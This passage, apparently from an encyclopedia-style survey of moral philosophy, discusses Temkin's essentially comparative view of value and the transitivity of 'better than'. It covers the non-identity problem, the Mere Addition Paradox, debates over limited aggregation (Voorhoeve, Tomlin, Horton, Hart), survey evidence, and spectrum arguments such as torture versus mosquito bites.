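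But suppose the first person in O2 would be the twenty-first person in O1, the second would be the twenty-second, and so on. Everyone in O2 would then be ten units worse off in O1. The person at −11 in O2, for example, would be at −21 in O1. O1 would also contain twenty more people, all with miserable lives. Temkin concludes that O2 is better, and that we can see this only by comparing how particular people fare in each outcome.

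In a variation, "equally good" is not transitive. O3, O4 and O5 all have the same levels as O1. No one in O3 exists in O4 or O5, so O3 seems exactly as good as each of them. But everyone in O5 also exists in O4 and is ten units worse off there, so O4 seems worse than O5.

This variation needs an infinite population. If the same finite group of people existed in both outcomes, with the same number at each level, the totals would be equal, so one outcome could not be worse for everybody. Someone who distrusts intuitions about infinity can therefore set these cases aside, but that distrust gives them no reason to set aside the planets case.

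### A cycle with three people

In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz produces a cycle with only three people. The numbers show how well off each person is, and a dash means that the person does not exist.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | – |
| Betty | – | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | – | 20 |

Suppose that one world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Only Alan exists in both A and B, and he is better off in A, so A is better than B. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and she is better off in B, so B is better than C. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and he is better off in C, so C is better than A.

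Temkin's view gives the same three verdicts if we consider each pair alone, but not if all three worlds are available. Nobody exists in all three, so everyone is a dependently existing person and only harm matters. A harms Chico by 15 units, C harms Betty by 15, and B harms Alan by only 5. B therefore does the least harm, although A is better than B when they are the only two options. Anyone who applies the view has to say which outcomes are available.

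Muñoz uses the cycle to question whether we need comparative values. We can give each world fixed scores for each person, with a gap where a person has no score. World A has 10 for Alan, a gap for Betty, and 5 for Chico. To compare two worlds, we ignore anyone with a gap in either one. The cycle reappears, although no score has changed. We could also describe it as Temkin would, by saying that A has a value of 10 compared with B and 5 compared with C.

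Both descriptions give the same rankings. Muñoz attributes to Broome the thesis that theories of value are equivalent if they agree on every ranking, but he suspects that it is false and prefers the fixed scores. Betty's happiness is one of the ways World B is good, even when we compare B with a world in which she does not exist.

The fixed scores work well for the principle that Muñoz states, which compares two worlds at a time. They do not fully capture Temkin's view, on which adding World C can reverse the ranking of A and B, because a rule that uses only the scores of A and B cannot produce that reversal.

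### When a choice determines who will exist

The most serious objection to the Narrow Person-Affecting View is what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who would have a poor start but a life worth living, or wait and have a different child with a better start. Most people think it would be better to wait. But the first child would never exist if she waited, so having that child harms nobody in Temkin's sense. If the woman would fare equally well either way, the view gives no reason to prefer waiting.

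The same thing can happen on the scale of planets. Suppose the A people would be at 1000 either way, and we could add either ten billion C people at 800 or ten billion D people at 1100. These outcomes would be equally good on the Narrow Person-Affecting View.

Miserable lives are a further problem for Temkin's definition. If someone whose life is worse than nothing would exist in only one outcome, there is no alternative in which that person exists and is better off, so creating them does no harm under the definition. Yet Temkin counts the twenty extra people in O1 against that outcome, which his definition doesn't justify.

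Temkin concedes that the view is implausible in non-identity cases and, as stated, in "a host of other cases". He still thinks it is relevant to many comparisons, including those between the planets.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross objected to an earlier version of Temkin's argument, which relied on the principle that one outcome is worse than another only if it affects people for the worse. Norcross found the principle plausible but argued that it fails in exactly the situations where Temkin needs it. Temkin replied that most of his claims survived the criticism.

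Norcross's objection also has some force against the later version. When the same people exist in every outcome, applying the view as we did to IV and V amounts to adding up gains and losses, which gives a transitive ranking. Transitivity can fail only when the outcomes contain different people, as they do in the non-identity problem.

But the two kinds of case do not fully overlap. In non-identity cases, some people take the place of others, as in Muñoz's cycle, where World B contains Betty at 20 and World A contains Chico at 5. Someone moved by the non-identity problem can reasonably deny that A is better than B. In I, IV and V, however, no one replaces anyone else. The only difference in who exists is whether the C people do, and IV and V contain the same people. Even if we stopped applying the view to replacements, the judgments about these three outcomes would still violate transitivity.

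In *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*, Ross (2015) argues that all of Temkin's formulations of the principle face serious problems, and proposes an alternative that keeps their spirit. Ross also argues that someone can accept such a view without rejecting transitivity.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

The Narrow Person-Affecting View also yields the three judgments in Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Suppose the ten billion people in A are at level 100. In A+ they are still at 100, and another ten billion people exist at 50. In B, all twenty billion are at 80.

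A+ is no worse than A, because the original people fare equally well in both and the added people do not count. B is better than A+, because the same people exist in both, and the added people gain 30 units each while the original people lose only 20. A is better than B, because the original people are 20 units worse off in B and the added people again do not count. The added people's welfare affects a comparison only when they exist in both outcomes.

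On this view, each judgment can be correct given the factors relevant to that comparison, and the paradox comes from expecting all three to fit into one ranking. Someone who keeps transitivity could give up the claim that A is better than B, but repeating the argument then leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Person-affecting reasons also make it matter who is in A+. Horta contrasts two ways of moving from A to A+. In one, everyone in A keeps the same high level of well-being and a worse-off group is added. In the other, half of the people in A drop to the lower level, and new people take their places at the high level and fill the rest of the lower level. Both changes produce the same pattern of well-being, but only the second makes anyone in A worse off. On an impersonal view, the two versions of A+ must compare with A in the same way.

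Parfit called the inequality in A+ a bad feature, but also said that it does not make A+ worse than A. Dancy considers two ways to reconcile these claims. We could say that the inequality is bad but leave it out when comparing A+ with A. Dancy suspects that this position is unstable, because valuing the outcomes separately would give us a transitive ranking, but comparing them would not. Or we could treat A+ as one of Moore's organic wholes, and say that the bad feature it contains does not make it worse. But that would preserve transitivity, so Parfit's three judgments would contradict one another again. Although he criticizes Temkin, Dancy concludes that only the comparative view avoids real incoherence here, and that its only drawback is the failure of transitivity.

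### A computer test of giving up transitivity

The 2023 computer check showed that Parfit's three judgments are consistent if the betterness relation only has to be free of cycles. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) tested a wider range of conditions with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

They encoded the judgments in a logic of conditional obligation, where a betterness relation ranks possible worlds and something is obligatory under a condition if it holds in all the best worlds that meet the condition. "A is at least as good as B" means that A is permissible, given that either A or B holds. "A is better than B" means that, under the same condition, A is permissible and B is forbidden. They translated the claim that A+ is no worse than A as the claim that A+ is at least as good as A.

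Parent and Benzmüller then added various assumptions about the ranking of worlds and tested them. They used Sledgehammer, which calls on automated theorem provers, to look for a contradiction, and Nitpick to search for a small model in which all the statements are true. They repeated the tests with three rules for reading obligations. Under the optimal rule, a world is best if it is at least as good as every other world that meets the condition. Under the maximal rule, a world is best if no such world is better. The third rule, from the philosopher David Lewis, does not require a best world to exist.

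| Assumption about the ranking of worlds | Optimal | Maximal | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Transitive, with every pair comparable | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Transitive | inconsistent | inconsistent if finite | inconsistent |
| Interval order | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Quasi-transitive | consistent | inconsistent if finite | consistent |
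| Acyclic | consistent | consistent | consistent |

In this table, "transitive" describes the relation "at least as good as". Quasi-transitivity requires only that "better than" be transitive, and acyclicity requires only that "better than" never form a cycle. An interval order allows "equally good" to be nontransitive when differences are too small to notice, as with Persson's pins.

With no assumptions and the optimal rule, Nitpick found a model with three worlds in which a world where A holds is better than one where B holds, the B world is better than one where A+ holds, and the A and A+ worlds are equally good. Under the maximal rule, Sledgehammer derived a contradiction from transitivity for up to seven worlds, and the tools timed out on larger numbers. Parent and Benzmüller then proved by hand that, under this rule, the judgments are consistent with transitivity only if there is an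 endless series of better and better worlds where B holds. They consider this way of avoiding the contradiction questionable, because the maximal rule causes other problems when such series exist.

They recommend weakening transitivity rather than rejecting it entirely, and mention quasi-transitivity and acyclicity as options. But quasi-transitivity helps only if A, A+ and B are descriptions that may hold in several worlds. Temkin compares complete outcomes, and for these the original contradiction requires only the transitivity of "better than", which quasi-transitivity preserves. When each letter stands for a single outcome, acyclicity is the only one of the two that allows all three judgments.

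Acyclicity would still be enough for choosing among the three outcomes, since none is better than A. But the Narrow Person-Affecting View violates acyclicity, because it produces full cycles in Muñoz's example and in the altered version of the planets. The encoding also leaves out who exists in each outcome, so we can use it to check which principles are consistent with Parfit's judgments, but not whether facts about identity justify giving up transitivity.

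### What to do and what to hope for

Temkin describes the planets as options for people who start in outcome I, which suggests a different reading of his judgments. Perhaps the A people have no duty to give up 200 units each so that the C people can exist, even though V would be a better outcome than I.

Horta develops three principles that fit many person-affecting intuitions. The first gives priority to people who exist in the actual world, the second to people who exist in whichever outcome comes first, and the third to people whose identity is already settled. Suppose A+ is actual and we could move to A, where the worse-off group would not exist. All three principles imply that staying in A+ is better, because that group already exists and has good lives. If A is actual, moving to A+ need not be an improvement, because the extra people have never existed.

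Horta thinks the Internal Aspects View can survive this apparent change in the value of A+ relative to A. If being actual is part of an outcome, then A when it is actual and A when it is merely possible are two different outcomes, each with its own fixed value. If being actual is not part of an outcome, then we are comparing more than the outcomes themselves. Horta accepts that this defence does not work for the Narrow Person-Affecting View, whose supporters must reject the Internal Aspects View, but he argues that people with person-affecting intuitions have other principles to choose from.

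In an earlier talk, Horta said that these three principles might bear on what we ought to do without showing which outcome is better. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, agrees and gives an example. In outcome Q, group A is well off and group B is worse off. In R, their positions are reversed. Considered by themselves, Q and R are equally good. Now suppose that only the A people exist at present, at a level between the two. Moving to Q would raise them and moving to R would lower them, so Horta's principles favour Q. If instead only the B people existed now, at that same level, the principles would favour R. We cannot infer from the first case that Q is better than R, because the same reasoning in the second case would imply that R is better than Q.

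Temkin adds that the comparative view predicts this result, since on that view Q and R can be equally good when they are the only alternatives but compare differently when there is a third. But a defender of the Internal Aspects View can explain the example just as easily by saying that Q and R always have the same value and only our reasons for choosing between them change.

It helps to imagine that nobody is choosing. Temkin says we should hope for O2 rather than O1 even if we have merely learned that one of the two will come about. That is a judgment about which outcome is better, although it relies on an infinite population. In the planets case, we can likewise ask whether a spectator should hope for I, with ten billion people at 1000, or for V, with the same people at 800 and another ten billion at 1100. Someone who would hope for V, but would not blame the A people for choosing I, can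 hold a transitive ranking in which IV and V are equal and both are better than I.

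## Deciding when benefits and harms may be added up

When two outcomes contain the same people, the Narrow Person-Affecting View compares them by adding up gains and losses. Adding seems reasonable when the gains and losses are of similar size, as they were on the planets. It is harder to accept when enormous numbers of people each gain a tiny amount and somebody else suffers terribly. Temkin thinks most people add in some comparisons and refuse to in others, and he describes their thinking with two principles.

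### The two Standard Views

The First Standard View covers benefits of similar quality. On this view, it is generally better for more people to receive a lower-quality benefit than for fewer people to receive a higher-quality one, provided that the larger group is sufficiently larger and the groups do not differ too much in how they start out or how much they gain. Kraut gives the example of two cancers, one only slightly more serious than the other. It is better for a large group to go into remission from the milder cancer than for a much smaller group to go into remission from the more serious one.

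The Second Standard View covers benefits of very different quality. If one kind of benefit is good enough and another slight enough, it is better for a relatively small number of people to receive the good one than for virtually any number of similarly situated people to receive the slight one. The same goes for harms. Temkin thinks it would be worse for fifty people to suffer from severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold.

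Temkin applies the same principles to pain within one life, replacing the number of people with the duration of the pain. A slightly milder pain is therefore generally worse if it lasts much longer. Here the Second Standard View also requires that the severe pain last long enough to damage the person's life and that the mild pain have little effect on it.

The First Standard View is consistent with additive aggregation, but the Second conflicts with it. A pain of intensity 0.01 that lasted 10,000 years would total 100 units, while two years at intensity 10 would total only 20, yet the two years are worse on the Second Standard View.

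The two views do not contradict each other by themselves, because they apply to different pairs. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total well-being, accepts the First and rejects the Second. Someone can also accept both, and faces a problem only when a series of small steps links the severe harm to the trivial one.

Voorhoeve objects that the principles are too vague to settle particular cases. Without knowing what "sufficiently low" and "virtually any number" mean, we cannot deduce that saving one life is better than curing a given number of headaches. He suggests Temkin could simply have claimed that curing one young person of a terminal illness is better than sparing any number of people a headache.

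### Cases against simple addition

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the best-known case against adding up well-being across people. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total well-being of one trillion units, and two trillion people at level 1 have twice as much. If more total well-being is always better, the second outcome is better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

But one can reject this conclusion without objecting to addition. If the original ten billion people exist in both outcomes, the second outcome is worse on the Narrow Person-Affecting View because those people are much worse off in it and the added people do not count.

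That explanation does not apply to an example from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, which concerns a single life. McTaggart compares a flourishing human life of a million years with a much longer oyster-like life that contains only the faintest good. If a flourishing year is worth 100 units and an oyster-like year is worth 0.001, the oyster-like life has the greater total after 100 billion years. Temkin says most people think the human life would be better for the one who lives it, no matter how long the oyster-like life lasts.

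In his own example, any number of people could each enjoy one lick of a lollipop, but only if an innocent person suffers unbearable agony for many years and then dies slowly and alone. Most people think it would be better if this did not happen. Part of the reaction may be anger at whoever would make such a bargain, but the outcome seems no better if the agony has a natural cause.

Giving finite extra weight to people who are badly off does not avoid these results. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) describe a mild ailment that lasts from age 20 to 80 and lowers the quality of each year by a thousandth. By simple addition, a thousand cases equal the death at 20 of someone who would otherwise have lived in good health until 80. A Norwegian committee proposed giving large health burdens three times the weight of small ones. Three thousand cases would then equal the death, and any larger number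 would still take priority over it.

Total utilitarians accept such results and explain why they think our intuitions mislead us. Temkin calls their position admirably consistent, but replies that we also care about how well-being is distributed and how that distribution affects people's lives.

### A ceiling on small goods

We can block these trades and still give every outcome a fixed score if, as in Temkin's capped model, we limit the total value that low-quality goods can contribute. Suppose that a million lollipop licks are worth 25 units, a billion are worth 49.95, and no number of licks is worth as much as 50. If preventing the agony is worth 80, no number of licks can outweigh it.

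A cap alone cannot produce a cycle. Each outcome has one score, which does not depend on the alternatives, so the ranking is transitive. Someone can therefore keep both the Second Standard View and transitivity, but must limit the First. If we start with a severe harm and keep replacing it with slightly milder ones, we must eventually reach a harm whose cap is too low for any number of cases to outweigh the harm just before it.

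The cap also makes the value of helping someone depend on how many others receive the same help. In the example, a million licks beyond the first billion would add only about 0.00005 units, although each lick is as pleasant as the ones before. The result is more troubling with headaches, because sparing a million people a headache would hardly matter if we had already spared a billion others.

### Intuitions about huge numbers

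Defenders of addition can say that the ceiling is an illusion. Broome doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about very large numbers, since even the best philosophers cannot intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. Voorhoeve notes psychological research suggesting that we undervalue saving large numbers from harm. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll observe that we may feel little difference between saving 87 people and saving 88, although the extra life is worth as much as any other. Likewise, a billion headaches may feel little worse than a million.

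This explains why people underrate large numbers, but not why they would say that no number of headaches could outweigh a death. The felt importance of the headaches would have to approach a limit as their number grows. Research suggests that untrained number sense is roughly logarithmic, and logarithms grow slowly but without limit. So insensitivity to numbers would lead us to require far too many headaches to outweigh a death, but not to say that no number is enough. A defender of addition needs evidence that people's sense of moral importance has a limit, and would then have to show that the limit is a mistake.

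The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues from ordinary practice instead. A higher speed limit saves many drivers a little time and predictably causes some deaths, yet few people think allowing one is wrong. If small conveniences can outweigh these deaths, it is hard to see why enough headaches could not outweigh a death. One reply is that each driver accepts a small risk in return for a personal benefit, whereas the person who dies so that others can avoid headaches gets nothing. That is a good reason to treat the choices differently, but it is less obviously a reason to rank the outcomes differently, since in both cases someone dies and many people gain a little.

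Mann (2026), in *The Relevance View*, defends intuitions against adding from the charge that they are unreliable because the numbers are unimaginably vast.

### What people think about adding up

Temkin has asked thousands of people at his lectures two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly less intense one that lasted two, three or five times as long. The second is whether, over a very long life, it would be better to have fifteen mosquito bites a month plus two years of excruciating torture, or sixteen bites a month and no torture. The torture would have no lasting effects, and a pill would erase all memory of it. He estimates that over 95 percent chose the shorter, more intense pain, and over 95 percent chose the extra bite, however long the life.

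These questions are about a single life, but Temkin also says that most people share his views about benefits to different people. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin offers no evidence for this. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of, by the economists Frank Cowell, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, found that only a minority accepted both adding benefits up in some cases and refusing to do so in others.

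The economists questioned 642 British and Norwegian students. They asked whether a change that would cost every rich person £1, no matter how many rich people there were, would be a good idea if it raised one poor person's income by a large enough amount. They also asked about leximin, the rule that we should first make the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst off, and so on. Overall, 33 percent approved of the change and rejected leximin.

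The figure is an imperfect measure because some students may have thought that losing £1 does a rich person no harm, and others may have objected to taking people's money without their consent.

Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden also proved that someone who rejects both extremes cannot consistently accept transitivity together with three modest principles: that an outcome is better if everyone has more, that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one does not make things worse, and that duplicating the whole population leaves the ranking unchanged.

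In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) reports a later survey about health. The 532 respondents were mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a European philosophy mailing list. They answered whether there was any number of paraplegias that we should prevent rather than save one young adult's life, and whether there was any such number of mild one-day headaches.

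| Enough paraplegias? | Enough headaches? | Theories that agree | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Utilitarianism, and views that give finite extra weight to the worse off | 4.1% |
| Yes | No | Limited aggregation | 63.9% |
| No | No | Maximin | 31.2% |
| No | Yes | None of these | 0.8% |

The most popular answer among respondents was limited aggregation, which allows many lesser harms to outweigh a greater one only if the lesser harms are serious enough. But Voorhoeve warns that the respondents were probably unusually interested in the question and may not be typical even of philosophers.

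Luptakova and Voorhoeve then surveyed a sample chosen to resemble the British population. They described to participants a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, paraplegia, and a fatal autoimmune disorder. Participants advised the director of a health system on whether to fund a programme for the fatal disorder or one for a milder condition. At first each programme would cure 100 people. Those who chose the programme for the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth choosing, or that no number would be enough.

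Luptakova and Voorhoeve had 389 participants after excluding a few faulty responses and people who did not rank the three conditions in the expected order of severity. Participants ruled out every number of nail cures in 71 percent of answers, but every number of paraplegia cures in only 13 percent. About 33 percent of participants gave answers that fitted limited aggregation, 12 percent unlimited addition and 12 percent leximin.

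The remaining 44 percent fitted none of these, usually because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and to curing 100 of the fatal disorder. Some may have disliked having to choose. Others may have thought that an adviser is permitted to favor either group, since a person is permitted to save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life.

Unlimited addition was unpopular in both health surveys, but only a third of the public favored limited aggregation in the more representative one. Both surveys asked what a health system should do, and someone could give priority to the dying person out of fairness or respect while still thinking that the outcome with more cures would be better.

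### Voorhoeve's rule

The most detailed rule for limited aggregation is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed to explain why we should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one life, but should save one life rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. It has five parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to be helped.
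2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from paraplegia 40, and a claim to be spared a headache 0.01. Three paraplegias outweigh one death by 120 to 100. Twenty thousand headaches would total 200, but headaches are not relevant to a death, so they do not count. Unlike the capped model, the rule gives the millionth relevant claim the same weight as the first.

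Voorhoeve justifies the rule as a compromise between two ways of treating people as equals. One is to count every claim of the same strength equally, so that satisfying ten is ten times as important as satisfying one. The other is to respect the separateness of persons by comparing different people's competing claims one to one. The strongest claim wins every such comparison, and the weaker the claims we satisfy instead, the further we depart from this approach.

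Voorhoeve decides whether a weaker claim is relevant by imagining its holder choosing between it and a stranger's stronger claim. It is relevant if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. People may give their own interests some priority, so someone about to become paraplegic may use their only medicine on themselves, even if it could save a stranger's life, and we can sympathise with their wish to come first. But someone about to have a headache may not use the medicine on themselves instead of saving the stranger.

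The philosopher John Halstead objects that anyone could adjust the two approaches to get the desired answers. Voorhoeve replies that moral theorists normally look for principles that explain our confident judgments and cohere with deeper ideals. The test does have some independent support, since our belief that people may favour themselves within limits doesn't depend on whether we care about headaches. But it is less clear why a public official, who has no personal stake, should decide how to count someone's claim by what that person may do with their own medicine.

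Other rules use a fixed threshold instead of comparing claims. On one version, any gain to people below a certain level of well-being takes priority over any gain above it, and gains below the threshold add up normally. The Dutch health authority also uses a fixed threshold, measuring burdens in quality-adjusted life years, where 1 is a year in full health. Treatment for an illness that deprives a patient of less than 0.1 of such a year annually does not qualify for public money that could save lives. Treatments for more serious illnesses qualify for up to €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 per quality-adjusted year gained, depending on severity.

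### One hundred people at level 1

An example that Voorhoeve takes from Temkin distinguishes these rules without using vast numbers. A hundred people are all at level 1 on a scale where 0 is as bad as dying young and 100 is a long life in good health. We can either raise one of them by 99 units or raise everyone by 1.

| Rule | Who should gain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Everyone | 100 units are more than 99 |
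| Leximin | Everyone | The worst off end up at 2 instead of 1 |
| Finite extra weight for the worse off | Everyone | The total is larger, and all of it goes to people near the bottom |
| Fixed threshold, at level 2 or higher | Everyone | At most 99 of the one person's units fall below the threshold |
| First Standard View | No advice | The two benefits are too different in size |
| Second Standard View | The one person | If 1 unit is slight enough and 99 are good enough |
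| Capped model | Depends on the ceiling | The one person gains if one-unit benefits cannot add up to the value of 99 units |
| Aggregate Relevant Claims | Depends on relevance | The one person gains if a claim to 1 unit is irrelevant |

Temkin's principle favours the one person, whose life would change completely. Voorhoeve would rather help everyone, although he describes the principle as similar to his own.

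The two preferences are easier to reconcile when we consider how much one unit is worth. Voorhoeve assumes that the scale comes from people's choices between gambles, so one unit is worth as much as a 1 percent chance of a long healthy life instead of an early death, which is much more than avoiding a headache. Someone at level 1 might be permitted to keep that unit instead of giving it up for a stranger. If so, the small claims are relevant. The person who could gain 99 would gain 1 anyway, so they have only 98 units at stake, while the other people together have 99.

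Another argument for helping everyone is that, if the hundred people did not know which of them would receive the large benefit, each would have a 1 percent chance of gaining 99 units. That is an expected gain of 0.99 units, slightly less than a certain gain of 1. Someone who favours the one person has to explain why we should choose a distribution that everyone would have had reason to vote against beforehand.

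### Groups whose members have different claims

So far, everyone within a group has had the same claim. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, shows that limited aggregation faces problems when claims within a group differ. In Tomlin's examples, ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but mild impairments are irrelevant to death. Voorhoeve's fourth clause then has two readings.

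On one reading, we compare every claim with the strongest claim anywhere. If a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, the mild claims are relevant and together outweigh the severe ones, so the crew heads for the hundred. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the hundred. The mild claims are no longer relevant when compared with that person's claim, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew must now turn around and save the ten because the group it was about to save included someone in even greater need.

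On the other reading, we compare each claim only with the claims of the opposing group. Suppose that ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death. We then add one mildly impaired person to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The one person's claim counts because it competes with severe impairments, but the billion claims don't count because they compete with a death. The single added claim could therefore tip the decision in favour of the dying person's side, even though the other side gained a billion equally strong claims.

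The lifeboat case violates the principle that adding a claim to a group cannot make the group less worth saving, and the case of the billion violates the principle that equal claims should have equal weight. Tomlin found counterexamples to two further readings and suspects that no reading can satisfy both principles. He mainly discusses whom we should save, but he says the same problems arise for Temkin's claims about which outcomes are better.

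Kamm's idea of respect, which Voorhoeve also uses, does not help here. It may be disrespectful to let someone die in order to cure mild ailments, but turning the lifeboat around does not show the dying person any respect.

A newer approach matches claims against one another in sequence instead of measuring them all against one standard. Van Gils and Tomlin, in *Relevance Rides Again?*, find that it avoids some of these problems but has difficulty with ties. Suppose we can save one person from death, or save another person from death and a third from a sore throat. If the two deaths cancel out, only the sore throat remains to determine whose life we save. Avoiding that result was one of the original reasons for limiting aggregation.

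### Horton's dilemma

The philosopher Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every form of limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains it with four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two cases of each harm equal one of the next worse, and a harm is relevant to those up to two steps worse. Limited aggregation then gives these results:

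| Choice | Whom to save |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | The limbs |
| 100 paraplegias or 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | The person facing death |
| 100 paraplegias or 5 lost limbs | The people facing paraplegia |

Suppose a hospital gives a ward with the dying person priority over a ward with the thousand threatened fingers. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia join the first ward, and five who may lose a limb join the second. A rule that matches the death with the limbs, and the paraplegias with the fingers, now favours the second ward, even though the first received more new patients and their conditions are worse.

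A rule can avoid this by still favouring the ward with the dying person. But it then implies that two groups of harms can each be outweighed separately and yet prevail when combined. The limbs outweigh the death and the fingers outweigh the paraplegias, but the death and the paraplegias together outweigh the limbs and the fingers together.

Hart agrees that the first result would be devastating, but says limited aggregation can avoid it. The second result is unavoidable, because the last two rows of the table favour the death and the paraplegias, while the first two favour the limbs and the fingers. Whichever side wins the combined choice is made up of two groups that lost in one of the pairings.

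Hart considers this result tolerable because combinations often have values that their parts do not. A bookend is more valuable with its pair, and a football team of individually weaker players may win because they play well together. But in these examples each part affects what the others can do, whereas one patient's lost finger does not change another's paralysis, and the only thing that changes is whether the finger counts. Someone who accepts Hart's reply about the goodness of outcomes, and not just about whom to save, has therefore moved towards the Essentially Comparative View.

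Additive aggregation avoids the problem. If a lost finger counts as 1, a limb as 2, a paraplegia as 4 and a death as 8, the thousand fingers outweigh the death from the start. After the new patients arrive, the side with the fingers still has the larger total, 1,010 to 408. This is consistent, but it requires letting someone die to save other people's fingers.

### Recent versions and extensions

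Horton later argued that limited aggregation gives unacceptable results when people face risks and make several decisions over time. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same arguments work without risk. Wu concludes that the real conflict is between limited aggregation and certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together. Wu rejects those principles, partly because they also conflict with common intuitions about when people may favour themselves.

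Liao and Lim (2024) try to avoid the objections from Tomlin and Norcross with a fixed threshold that separates claims regardless of which other claims they compete with. A dying person's arrival then cannot make other claims irrelevant. But a fixed threshold creates a sharp break between harms just above it and harms just below it.

Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that doubts about aggregation conflict with longtermism, the view that we have compelling moral reason to improve the prospects of people in the very far future. The expected benefits of doing so are enormous in total, but each future person's claim to our help is extremely weak. If such weak claims cannot together outweigh much stronger ones, the size of the total benefit does not show that we should help future people first.

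Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin but thinks Voorhoeve's version cannot plausibly guide choices among more than two options. Mann's solution is a "binary contrastive" account of the moral reasons that claims provide, which ties those reasons to comparisons between pairs of options.

Mann also develops a rule for choosing between populations, in which relevance limits how far the well-being of possible people can add up. Voorhoeve's rule was not designed for such choices, because it starts from people's claims to be helped, and someone who will exist only if we choose the larger population has no obvious claim to be created. To rule out the Repugnant Conclusion, a defender of limited aggregation would have to explain how barely worthwhile lives can be irrelevant to excellent ones even when nobody has a claim to either kind of life.

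## Testing a set of judgments for cycles with a spectrum of cases

Someone who adds up harms in some comparisons but not in others may never notice a conflict between their judgments, because ordinary choices rarely put the relevant cases side by side. A spectrum argument arranges these cases in a series, so that we can check our judgments about neighbouring cases against our judgment about the two ends.

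### How to build a spectrum

Anyone can construct one of these arguments to test their own judgments:

1. Pick two dimensions, such as the intensity of a pain and its duration.
2. Choose a severe intensity and a trivial one, and divide the distance between them into small steps.
3. Starting from a severe pain, go down one step in intensity and find a duration long enough to make the new pain worse.
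4. Repeat this until the pain is trivial.
5. Compare the last pain with the first, ignoring everything in between.

If each pain is worse than the one before it, transitivity implies that the last is worse than the first. Someone who accepts each step but thinks the first is worse than the last has cyclic judgments.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, states the general form of a spectrum argument using pleasures. The spectrum starts with an ecstatic pleasure that lasts a few hours and descends through levels of intensity to one that is barely noticeable. Thomas's generating principle holds that for any pleasure at one level, there is a better pleasure at the next level down. Repeatedly applying the principle gives a series in which each pleasure is better than the one before. By transitivity, some barely noticeable pleasure is then better than the ecstatic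 one, which many people find impossible to believe.

The principle can require different increases in duration at different steps, so doubling may be enough at one level while another needs a hundredfold increase. The argument can also use any relation that seems transitive, not just "better than". But Thomas counts something as a spectrum argument only if its conclusion is implausible and its principle is compelling partly because neighbouring levels are so close. Thomas suspects that such arguments often go wrong because of vagueness.

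We have to fix the levels of intensity in advance, because otherwise the steps can keep shrinking and never reach the trivial end. This is why the economist Ken Binmore and Voorhoeve compared an early version of the argument to Zeno's paradox in 2003. Suppose a pain's badness is its intensity multiplied by t/(t + 1), where t is its duration in years. Two years at intensity 100 then have a badness of about 67. We can always make a pain worse by doubling its duration and slightly lowering its intensity, but the reduction has to get smaller each time. No pain with an intensity below 66 could be as bad as the two-year pain, however long it lasted. Someone who measured badness this way could accept every step in the shrinking series and still have a transitive ranking.

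### Torture and mosquito bites

Temkin builds his best-known series from two questions he asks at lectures. One compares a pain with a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long, and the other compares torture with mosquito bites. Every life in the series is very long and includes fifteen mosquito bites a month. The first life also contains two years of pain as intense as torture. Each later life replaces the previous life's additional pain with a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long, until the last life adds only one more bite a month for most or all of its length.

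If each life is worse than the one before, the last must be the worst. But the last life has only sixteen bites a month instead of fifteen, and most people think it is much better than the life with torture.

Temkin reports that at a 2012 lecture in Barcelona, all of the roughly forty people present voted for the shorter, more intense pain, and all but one voted for the extra bite. He adds, half in jest, that the few dissenters are usually being difficult, suspecting a trick or misunderstanding the question.

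If Temkin's informal estimate of over 95 percent for each answer is right, and the same people answered both questions, at least 90 percent must have given both answers. That would not show that 90 percent have cyclical judgments. When Temkin asks about the milder pain, he does not specify how intense either pain is or how long it lasts, because he thinks the answer is the same in every case. But people often agree with a general claim and then reject one of its instances. To find out whether someone's judgments form a cycle, we would have to describe every pair of neighbouring lives and ask about each pair.

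Describing them would also reveal a gap in the series. The torture fills every waking moment for two years, whereas a monthly bite is only an occasional nuisance, so at some point the series must move from continuous to occasional pain. A careful version would reduce the frequency of the pain gradually too.

### How long the pain would last

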